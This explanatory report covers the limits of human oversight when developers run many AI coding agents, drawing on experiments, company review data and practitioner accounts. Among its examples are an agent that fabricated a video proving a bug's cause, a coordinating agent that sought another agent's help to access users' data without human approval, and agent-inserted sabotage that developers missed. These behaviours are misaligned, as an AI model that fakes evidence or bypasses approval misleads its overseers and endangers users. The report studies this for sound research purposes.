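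With ParallelPilot, 14 of the 16 developers finished all six tickets, compared with 8 without it. The differences in the last three rows were not statistically significant.

Running more agents probably explains only part of the gain. The peak number of agents rose by 41%, but tickets per minute rose by 63%, which suggests that each agent also spent less time idle or redoing work.

### What the dashboard speeds up

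ParallelPilot's three parts shorten different components of what Olsen and Wood call interaction time, the time a person takes to choose a machine, recall its situation, solve its problem and give the command.

The planning screen mainly shortens the last of these. The developer pastes in the tickets, and a language model works out which ones depend on each other or change the same file. It then proposes a schedule and writes the opening instruction for each agent. This also prevents conflicts that would create more work later. Developers' ratings of how well they understood the links between tasks rose from 3.44 to 5.50.

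The logging tool helps developers recall what each agent has been doing. For each session, it keeps a complete record, a medium-length account of decisions and progress, and a one-line summary. Developers rated the disruption from switching between sessions at 2.69 with ParallelPilot and 4.50 without it.

The status display helps developers choose which agent to attend to. It shows a card for each task, and a card blinks yellow when its agent asks a question, hits an error or has been inactive for a long time. The display therefore also reduces the time agents wait for someone to notice their problem. This kind of delay made up most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

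ParallelPilot does little to help with the remaining component, solving the problem. When an agent reports that it has finished, its card turns green to prompt the developer to check the result in the agent's own window. How long that check takes depends on the code.

The experiment tested the three parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Developers whose planning ratings improved most tended to gain most in tickets per minute. Those with better monitoring ratings tended to feel more efficient, but their output wasn't measurably higher. With 16 people, this is only a hint that planning mattered more.

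Some of the benefit may not require the software. Before using ParallelPilot, developers watched a five-minute video on how to supervise parallel agents. Eight developers used ParallelPilot first and then worked without it. Six of them said they still applied what they had learned, for example by asking which tickets would change the same file.

### Easier to track, but not to verify

Nine developers said they saw no difference between the setups in how easy the agents' output was to verify, four said it was easier with ParallelPilot, and three said it was easier without it. The dashboard showed them which agent needed attention, but they still had to read the code to judge whether the agent's approach was right.

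A good overview may even make that judgement harder. Some developers said that checking each session by hand had reminded them what the agent was doing, and that they lost this familiarity when the dashboard did the tracking. One described it as "giving up my internal representation". Another, with a plan on screen to move through, was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely.

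These comments and ratings are weak evidence about actual control. A study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement, and a developer can feel in control while approving bad code. The experiment didn't measure whether the finished work was correct. Developers didn't have to review or merge any code, and the researchers checked only that each ticket reported as finished had matching changes in the code.

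Counting review time would probably have made the gain much smaller. The developers finished a ticket about every 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and every 2.2 minutes with it. If each ticket also needed a five-minute review that they couldn't do while agents were running, those times would become 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the gain in output would fall from 63% to about 20%. With the 16-minute review from the earlier hypothetical, the gain would be about 8%.

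Twenty minutes is also too short for developers to forget what an agent was doing in the morning, or to get tired.

### Short waits and longer trials

Developers often start a second agent because they are waiting for the first. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 waits for an agent, with a median of about 75 seconds. Sixteen people used one agent at a time to make short videos or web apps. In one of their two tasks, they also had Sidecar, a side chat that could see the agent's work, point out its decisions and suggest ideas, but couldn't change anything.

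People spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. With Sidecar, they felt less scattered and more involved, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Six people said it helped them notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working.

A developer can therefore use the 75-second wait to start another agent or to understand the first one better. If she also needs 75 seconds to read each result and write the next instruction, the basic formula gives a fan-out of only 2. Pu and colleagues add that a person who turns to something else during a wait still has to monitor both tasks, because the agent may stall or ask a question at any moment.

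*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three much longer trials, lasting 7, 4 and 12 days, in which two organisers used an AI system to arrange real seminars and a workshop panel. A single agent did the coordinating, despite the system's name. It kept track of email exchanges with 6 to 11 invited speakers, and the organisers approved every action. The trials therefore show how one person can follow many email threads through one agent, but they don't test how one person supervises several agents. Both organisers said the system fitted well into their work.

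In a related two-day lab study, ten people became more willing to let the agent send emails without approval, with average ratings rising from about 3 to 4.3 out of 7. Their comfort didn't change significantly for emails that had to clarify something ambiguous. One participant skimmed the other features because the system flagged cases it couldn't determine how to handle. In a separate test of 100 scenarios, the flagging software was right about 93% of the time. A person who reads only flagged messages could miss some of the cases it got wrong, but the researchers didn't measure how often that happened.

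In a six-week trial by Kitano and colleagues, three research agents worked at once. According to Long and colleagues, the trial confirmed that running agents in parallel adds to the work of overseeing them. The agents produced more information than users could manage, so Kitano's team sorted the records into categories.

Running agents in parallel also makes it harder to measure productivity the usual way, by timing each task. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 57 developers did some tasks with AI and others without. It judged the timings unreliable for developers who ran several agents, and some developers said they worked on unrelated tasks while an agent was busy. Counting the correct results a person delivers in a whole session avoids this problem, but somebody has to check which results are correct.

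### How many errors people catch with one agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted known errors in an agent's work. Each of 36 people completed six short Python tasks with one coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case, in two. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

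Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is another reason not to treat ParallelPilot's ratings of control and trust as a measure of how well people were checking.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes went on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer checking took. But a developer with more agents has less time for each result, and these figures suggest that she would miss more defects.

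The drone experiments suggested that people check more once they know an aid has missed something. In this experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the increase.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. If the pattern holds, occasional visible failures by an agent won't keep its supervisor alert for long.

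A display can help people catch errors if it makes the results themselves easier to inspect. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people did arithmetic while an agent copied scores from a reference table into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent put two wrong scores in each column. With an ordinary chat window, an average of 2.51 errors remained in the spreadsheet. Adding a small window with text summaries made little difference (2.32 errors).

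Sidekick, the researchers' own display, reduced the number to 1.31 without significantly increasing the time people spent monitoring the agent. It used a second model to compare screenshots taken before and after each action, changed colour when actions kept failing, and, when the person returned, replayed what the agent had done. People's arithmetic scores didn't differ significantly between the displays.

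Anyone can check a copied score against a table in seconds, and a replay shows which cell to look at. Sidekick's success therefore doesn't show that a similar display would reveal a subtle programming mistake.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had less success with an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), they tested a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. A developer with such a display might supervise more agents because reviewing feels quicker and safer, and then let more errors through in total.

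Even explicit warnings don't guarantee that people will check an agent's work carefully. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor warned developers about the code, 56% still accepted it.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of agents and counted how many errors people caught. The developers using ParallelPilot chose how many agents to run, but nobody planted errors in the work. Dissanayake's and Chang's teams planted errors, but each participant had only one agent. Crandall and Cummings varied the number of robots from two to eight, and Wickens and colleagues varied how an automatic monitor failed. Researchers could use similar designs for agents.

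In the simplest experiment, researchers would give developers one, two, four or eight agents, plant silent defects in some of the agents' results, and count the defects that reach the finished program. If people caught the same share of defects with eight agents as with two, but agents waited longer for answers, then queues would be the main limit on how many agents one person can supervise, and much of what researchers learned from vehicles should apply. If the share fell as the number of agents grew, the limit would be people's ability to review the work.

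A second version would keep the number of agents fixed and vary how often they report their own failures. That would show whether developers check more when they know about false successes, and how much their other work suffers.

Either version would need to be larger than the existing studies. Suppose people catch 40% of defects with one agent and 25% with four. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, researchers would need roughly 150 defective results for each number of agents, even if every result counted as independent. Dissanayake and colleagues had 71 in total. The sessions would also need to last several hours to show how people review late in the day, and the tasks would need to be bigger than a single function. In research on everyday work, the 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also mostly gave their agents relatively small tasks, which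 made the results easier to review.

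## What workplace data show about the cost of review

Companies can't easily plant errors in their own products to test reviewers, but many have sent their reviewers far more agent-written code than before. Their records show what people do when finished work arrives faster than they can read it. The records also help test Bartolucci and Vivo's condition for AI to save human time, which is that reviewing a result and fixing its errors must take less time than doing the task by hand.

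### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly number of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months.

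| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that another person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Days per month on which a developer was active | 14.1 | 15.2 |

AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues estimate that it multiplied output by 1.5 to 2.09. The conditions were also unusually good, with many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. In code begun before 2022, developers who adopted AI produced only about 12% more, a difference that could be due to chance.

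Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment grew by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The number that only the author looked at rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, so comments are only a rough measure of how thorough a review was.

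AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to a decision, even when He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on them but didn't ask for more rounds of revision. The 20% figure measures elapsed time, including hours when the reviewer was doing something else, so it doesn't show that reading the changes took longer.

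The wait for thorough review also grew. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of the pull requests that received comments took more than about 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of the process. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests fell sooner because more of the work skipped thorough review.

Developers did all this in only slightly more working time. They were active about one more day a month, and their working day grew by about 40 minutes after they adopted AI. With this company's way of checking changes, an agent-written change therefore took less human time on average than one written by hand.

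It's less clear whether that would still be true if people had kept reviewing as thoroughly as before. To maintain the earlier share of pull requests with comments, the median reviewer would have had to comment on about six a month instead of three, which sounds manageable. But a few people did far more reviewing than the rest, and they may well have been at their limit. The target also counted only merged pull requests, so it gave developers a reason to write more code but not to review more.

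### Other companies and projects

Much of the extra code written with AI tools doesn't become released software. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

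The 180% and 30% figures cover different tools. The 180% includes agents that work unattended, but the economists calculated no effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software themselves. Excluding these agents, coding activity rose by 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human steps that AI hasn't sped up, such as reviewing changes and launching products, but these results don't show how much of it comes from review. The number of new apps in four app stores also rose without a matching rise in downloads, which suggests that many of the extra apps had few users, and more reviewers wouldn't have changed that.

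Open-source code from AI developers shows more directly how review changes as people run more agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

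The review rate fell below 30% for contributors classed as "fleet operators", who appear to rely most heavily on agents. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study found any traces of AI in pull requests. Running agents might explain the drop since then, but it can't explain why their work got less review to begin with.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of those surveyed, 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits from that answer.

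Reviews have also become slower since AI arrived for 38% of respondents, and faster for 25%. 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, but a manual review can be shallow. When asked how well they understood the code, 58% said they understood its intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

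Anthropic's output has grown much faster. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the company reports that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). The September figure looks like a peak, since Willison (2026), commenting on the report, describes a chart that shows about 17,000 a day early that month and 30,401 on the busiest day.

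At 16 minutes per change, as in the earlier hypothetical, it would take a thousand full-time reviewers, working a total of 8,000 hours a day, to review 30,000 changes daily. In May, 83 people would have been enough. Yet Anthropic describes its bottleneck as the infrastructure for storing, building and testing code, not review.

One reason may be that the company tries to use less human review per change. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that its engineers still own the final approval, but that review had to grow with output to avoid becoming a bottleneck. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, that team looks for the smallest amount of human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. A company can always relieve a review bottleneck by reading less, but the risk depends on how many of the errors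 it then misses show up as reverts or incidents.

### Why reading takes so long

Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up with writing because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

At the company He and colleagues studied, each developer's pull requests grew from about 370 changed lines per active day to about 820. If a reviewer could read 300 lines an hour closely enough to find mistakes, and everyone reviewed as much code as they submitted, each developer would spend about 2.7 hours a day reading code, up from about 1.2.

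Besides reading the changed lines, a reviewer often has to know what the change is for, what else depends on the code, and which alternatives would have been better. People who write code by hand learn much of this as they work, so a reviewer can ask them about it. A developer who gave an agent a two-line instruction may not know the answers either. Nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's own codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). In the LeadDev survey, only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

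AI can help rebuild that context, but its output also needs checking. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid.

Mistakes in agents' code can also be hard to see. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports that AI-written pull requests have 1.7 times the usual number of issues, and that the bugs are harder to spot because the code looks so polished. Clumsy code gives a reviewer some idea of where to look, but when every line looks competent, the reviewer has to read all of them with the same care. The reviewer can reject a change after finding one serious error, but has to rule out errors in all of it before approving it.

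By contrast, a remote operator can often answer a robotaxi's request for help by glancing at the video, and there is no more to check after a ten-mile ride than after a one-mile ride. Ten times as much code takes about ten times as long to read.

### When a computer can check the work

Some work that takes enormous effort to produce can be checked with hardly any human effort. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long, so one person reading 300 lines an hour would need about 28 years of full-time work to get through it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after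 its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

This was possible because the proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Each step has to follow by fixed rules from definitions, accepted assumptions or results that Lean has already checked. If one doesn't, Lean rejects the proof, however confidently an agent reports success. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand.

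When agents deliver a single result that a computer can check, the number of agents makes no difference to how hard it is to check. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, came from about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). No person could have followed them all, but nobody had to in order to establish that the proof was valid, because a computer could check it. An agent that went wrong along the way wasted computing time but couldn't make an invalid proof pass.

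People still had to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement is the right one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that people had already written a formal version for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Mathematicians could therefore examine the wording before anyone had a proof.

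The hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, the inputs for which its value is zero, lie on one line, apart from a known set at the negative even numbers. A formal version that left out that exception would be false, so it would have no valid proof and people would probably notice the mistake. A version that is too weak is more dangerous. If it defined the function incorrectly, for example, an agent might prove something easy that has nothing to do with prime numbers, and Lean would accept the proof. People also have to check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, though Lean can list those.

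The two Navier–Stokes results look similar but answer different questions. OpenAI proved that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on it. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that this can happen without any outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. Lean can confirm that each proof is valid, but a reader has to know the subject to tell which question each one answers.

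This remaining check is hard, but a longer proof doesn't add to it. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis can be the same whether the proof has 17 million lines or 76,000, the length of a later version that Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) checked by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading the shorter version at the same pace would take about 250 hours. That could be worthwhile for someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true, because a certificate of correctness doesn't explain why.

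Software tests fall between a Lean proof and a human reading.

| Kind of work | What a computer can settle | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | Every step is valid | The statement means what people intended |
| Code with tests | The code gives the expected results in the tested cases | The expected results are right, and the untested cases work too |
| Code without tests | The code runs | The whole change |

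A test covers particular examples, while a proof covers every case its statement mentions. A programmer might test a sorting function on a dozen lists, but could also prove that it works for every list, because the requirement is short: the output must be in order and contain exactly the same items. A shopping app has no such short description. Its complete formal specification might be as long as the program, and someone would have to review the specification instead.

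Tests can also be based on the same misunderstanding as the code, especially if the same agent writes both. Even a thorough process can miss a fault. The software vendor Tenki quotes Anthropic's account of a caching bug that "passed multiple human and automated code reviews" as well as several kinds of test. Tests save the most review time when someone can state the right result in advance, as when an agent has to make a function faster without changing what it returns.

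### What output counts and revert rates can hide

Counting merged pull requests shows how much work got through, but not how much of it was correct or useful. Developers can also raise the count by splitting their work. He and colleagues found no sign of such splitting, since pull requests got larger, but they couldn't measure what the extra code accomplished. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) documents a broad rise in public code activity on GitHub, but warns that the rise doesn't establish how much more usable software people produced.

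Companies often detect errors by looking at reverts, in which a developer undoes a change after merging it. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, which is good evidence against a wave of obvious failures. But a revert happens only if someone notices the problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it, so the statistics leave out errors that nobody notices.

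In a hypothetical team, one change in ten contains an error, and reviewers can catch 40 errors a month however many changes arrive. Then the number of changes doubles:

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with an error | 100 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 40 | 40 |
| Errors that lead to a revert | 6 | 12 |
| Errors that nobody finds | 54 | 148 |

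The team reverts about 0.6% of its changes in both months, although the number of undiscovered errors nearly triples. In this example, people notice 7.5% of the errors that get past review instead of 10%, perhaps because they know the code less well. If they still noticed 10%, the revert rate would rise to about 0.8%, a difference easy to miss among ordinary monthly fluctuations.

The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate falls. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, more than any other kind of change, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old or new code because they didn't have the company's list of known bugs.

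The researchers also checked whether AI-written changes led to more repairs. Within a week of merging one, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than after merging other changes. They were also about 5 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the extra bug fixes seem to reflect more activity in general rather than more mistakes. The researchers conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out undetected defects or code that is harder to maintain.

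The Claude Code team's figures look even better. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the team's merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share it had to revert fell by over 40%. But a team that cuts its reading time until reverts or incidents start to rise is protected only against errors that cause one or the other. Reviewing approved work again can reveal the others. In paddo's own projects, a second AI model examined 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29. These are one developer's logs, so the proportion may be very different elsewhere.

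Many companies don't measure even the errors that are discovered. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach the finished product, while 30% said their organisations track how much AI they use.

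## What people who run many coding agents report

Company records show how much agent-written code gets merged, but not how many agents a developer runs at once or what she looks at while they work. Long and colleagues asked 14 experienced users at Microsoft Research about both before building ParallelPilot, the dashboard that helped developers finish more tickets in their later experiment.

Eight of the 14 people typically ran three agents at once, and most ran two to four. The highest number each had ever run ranged from three to eight. One person also described assigning small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions.

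The invitation was for people with extensive experience running more than two sessions in parallel, so the sample would have left out developers who tried three agents and went back to one. Even the participants spent about as much of their coding time with a single agent (49%) as with several (45%).

People who run many coding agents usually started a second one because they were waiting for the first. With enough agents, they no longer have to wait. One person who ran five or six said it felt like coding full-time again, "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. In the capacity models, that corresponds to the person's utilisation being close to 100%, where queues grow fastest.

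### Keeping track of the agents

Ten of the 14 people arranged their screens to see every session at a glance. Five split the main screen between two to four sessions, which made the windows too small to show much detail. Others watched for the moving symbol on a terminal tab to stop, or kept the most important session large and the rest beside it. The remaining four of the 14 gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.

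Whatever the layout, people missed updates when they looked away, even briefly. They most often missed questions and errors, the two signals that needed an immediate response. One person would come across another session and find it "stuck there". In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, too, machines waited mostly because nobody had noticed their problem, though with agents the main harm was idle time.

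People also forgot what they had asked for. After concentrating on a second session, one person couldn't remember, or even find, the instructions for the first. Seven people kept text files of decisions and results, which they could read themselves or give to the next session. One of the 14 caught up by reading such files and added, "I'm not looking at code". If an agent wrote the file, the reader is relying on the agent's account of its work.

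Eleven people divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One who had let agents overlap spent longer reconciling their changes than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another. The number of agents a developer can use therefore depends partly on how much separate work there is, as with Olsen and Wood's maze robots.

### What developers check, and when

Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found four forms of oversight:

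- **Before the task**, developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and maintain a file of standing instructions.
- **During planning**, they draft a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces. One sometimes writes the crucial lines by hand to show the agent what to do.
- **While the agent works**, they can read its log and stop it.
- **Afterwards**, they review the result and send it back if necessary.

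The developers put most of their effort into planning and reviewing, and rarely watched an agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agents finished quickly. Intervening also didn't work well. One developer said a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. When developers noticed trouble during a run, they often did so through an indirect sign, such as an unusually long running time.

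Watching may have become more common since then. A year later, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed. The survey doesn't show how closely they watched, and many of the developers interviewed earlier might have counted a quick glance as watching.

The interviewees had developed four shortcuts for reviewing results. They treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries and code for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to judge.

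The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed that relying on passed tests is risky. Developers who trust the agent with unfamiliar work check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. Even reading all the code doesn't guarantee that a developer can tell whether it is right. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

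How much developers checked also depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues making decisions about the system relied on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

Developers also often have to repeat a review. When they send a result back for correction, they feel they have to reread all of it because the agent may have changed other parts. A result that takes 16 minutes to review can therefore take 32 if it needs one correction.

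Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 spoke before the agents of late 2025 and 2026 came out. Individual developers' accounts give a better idea of what has changed since.

### From reviewing one change to running a team

The software engineer Simon Willison had doubted that running agents in parallel was worthwhile, since keeping up with one agent's output was hard enough. When he wrote *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* in October 2025, he was only beginning to do it, and he still reviewed and merged only one significant change at a time. His other agents did work that needed little review, such as testing whether two software libraries worked together, explaining existing code or fixing minor warnings. He also gave them tasks with detailed specifications, because code is quicker to check when the reviewer has already decided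 how it should work.

Willison (2026) reports in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that by April 2026 he could run four agents on four different problems and typed about 5% of his code himself. He says the work left him "wiped out for the day" by about 11 a.m.

Addy Osmani took up this remark a few days later and put his own limit at three to four agents. *Your parallel Agent limit* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of a two-hour session with three tasks, each small enough to review in 30 minutes. If the reviews take place within the session, they fill 90 of the 120 minutes, leaving 30 for briefing agents and answering questions. A fourth review would fill the whole session, so review time alone is enough to explain his limit.

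Osmani judges that three well-reviewed agents produce more usable work than six half-supervised ones. In *The Orchestration Tax is You* (Osmani, May 2026), he also recommends giving isolated tasks to agents running in parallel in the background, but handling difficult bugs and design decisions one at a time. He suggests letting finished work pile up and reviewing it in one sitting, to avoid repeatedly recalling what each task was about. Remote assistants for robotaxis can't let requests pile up this way, because a car may be stopped in traffic.

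By autumn 2026, some developers had handed much of the coordination to an orchestrator. Oskar Groth, the only person at the Mac software company Cindori, used to copy bug reports from one agent's conversation to another and try to remember which agent was changing which code. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes his current setup, which has one orchestrator for each area, such as an app or customer support. Each orchestrator assigns every bug or feature to a separate agent, and a fresh agent reviews the code. A higher-level orchestrator follows up on stalled work and sends Groth a daily digest of items that need his attention.

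Groth's agents merged 478 pull requests for one app in two weeks and 662 for another in five days. If he had spent 16 hours a day reviewing the second app's pull requests, he would have had about seven minutes for each.

The quality of the orchestrator seems to matter a lot. Groth first used a similar arrangement in OpenAI's Codex, where he still often had to open individual conversations. The first app then received about 80 commits (saved changes) a week. After he moved to Claude Opus 5.5, it received 1,516 in one week. He says the setup was the same and attributes the increase to the model. The rise in commits since the start of the year overstates his progress, though, because he used to work for a day or more before saving one.

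In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window* (2026), Oliver Zehentleitner describes using seven agents to build an application that answers questions about a user's documents. Six wrote code, and the seventh coordinated them, reviewed their pull requests and merged them. He reports that the project took 78 hours, of which he worked 20 to 24, and produced more than 650 merged pull requests. Even if he had spent all his working time on the pull requests, he would have had about two minutes for each.

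Zehentleitner checked the running application and found faults that the tests had missed, such as a chart that used sources he had deselected, and report paragraphs that skipped the application's own verification step without warning. The coordinating agent also made mistakes. It once asked another agent to do something that required Zehentleitner's approval because it involved real users' data. The other agent refused because approval passed on by an agent didn't count.

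Conor Bronsdon goes further in *My Robot Army* (2026) and says he no longer reads code, except critical code where a failure could be life-threatening. An agent writes a change and runs automatic checks, and models from other developers review it. A lead model then verifies their findings, repeats the checks on the final version, and decides whether it is ready to merge. Bronsdon handles exceptions and decisions that need human judgement.

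This is management by exception. It should work better than the AI judges in Advani's study, which only read records of what agents had done, because Bronsdon's lead model runs the checks again. But Bronsdon will hear about an error only if a test or a model detects it.

Even the evidence an agent supplies can be false. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Dan Luu describes asking an agent to find the change that had introduced a bug and to prove its answer with a video. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But when Luu repeated the test by hand, it turned out that the agent had fabricated the whole demonstration in an artificial browser environment. Luu still thinks that very thorough testing can replace human review, having seen one such process produce better software than any process that relied on review.

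| Account | Agents | Work | What the person checks | What software checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osmani, spring 2026 | 3 to 4 | Tasks sized for a two-hour session | Each result, for up to 30 minutes | Routine points that a test or screenshot can prove |
| Zehentleitner, October 2026 | 7, including a coordinator | A new application | The running product and access to user data | Code, through tests and the coordinator |
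| Bronsdon, October 2026 | A lead agent and others | Software such as a podcast-editing tool | Exceptions and judgement calls | Code, through tests and other models |
| Groth, October 2026 | An orchestrator for each area, with others under it | Mac apps, support and marketing | Questions and decisions that the orchestrators pass on | Code, through a fresh agent |

### Why the numbers differ

Some of the difference comes from how people count. Zehentleitner's seven agents recorded 138.5 hours of activity over the 78 hours of the project, so on average about 1.8 were active at once. That would be his fan-out by Olsen and Wood's method, which counts only active robots, although the average includes the hours when he was asleep or away. Someone else who says "seven agents" may mean seven that work all day.

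The work also differs. The person with 20 cloud sessions gave them small, unrelated issues. Willison's early research tasks often produced code he never meant to keep, so mistakes did little harm. Zehentleitner was building something new and could test it as a user would, which is harder in a large old program with many interdependent parts.

The biggest difference is probably how much a person reads. Osmani allows up to 30 minutes for each result, while Zehentleitner had at most two minutes for each pull request. The comparison is rough, since one of Osmani's tasks may produce several pull requests, but it shows that running more agents isn't evidence of a greater ability to supervise them. Groth and Zehentleitner got more done by giving up most line-by-line review. Whether that was wise depends on how many errors their other checks miss.

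An orchestrator removes some of the work of running many agents without reducing the checks on their output. Patrick McKenzie, a consultant, reports in Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) that two or three agents were about the most he could sensibly run in a terminal alongside his own programming. At a hedge fund, he now uses an orchestrator that can run from two to more than a hundred agents. He no longer has to write code or switch between windows, and he can get ten new agents with a short message. Because many small pull requests create extra work, he has the agents combine quick fixes into batches. But someone still has to check whether the changes are right, and adding agents doesn't make that faster.

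### Fatigue

Developers who run several agents often describe the work as tiring. One of Long's interviewees said the brain would be "fried quickly" by following different features at once, and another found working with several agents "a little more tiring" than working with one. Groth quotes a developer who runs up to 10 agents on most days and also reports feeling fried by evening.

This is partly because agents take over the routine work and leave people with the decisions. A participant in *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) says the mental load can shift from the complexity of a task to switching between tasks. Willison says interruptions now disrupt him much less, because an agent needs only about two minutes of instructions every now and then. But the capacity formulas count only the minutes an interaction takes, and two minutes spent on a design decision can be more tiring than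 two minutes of typing.

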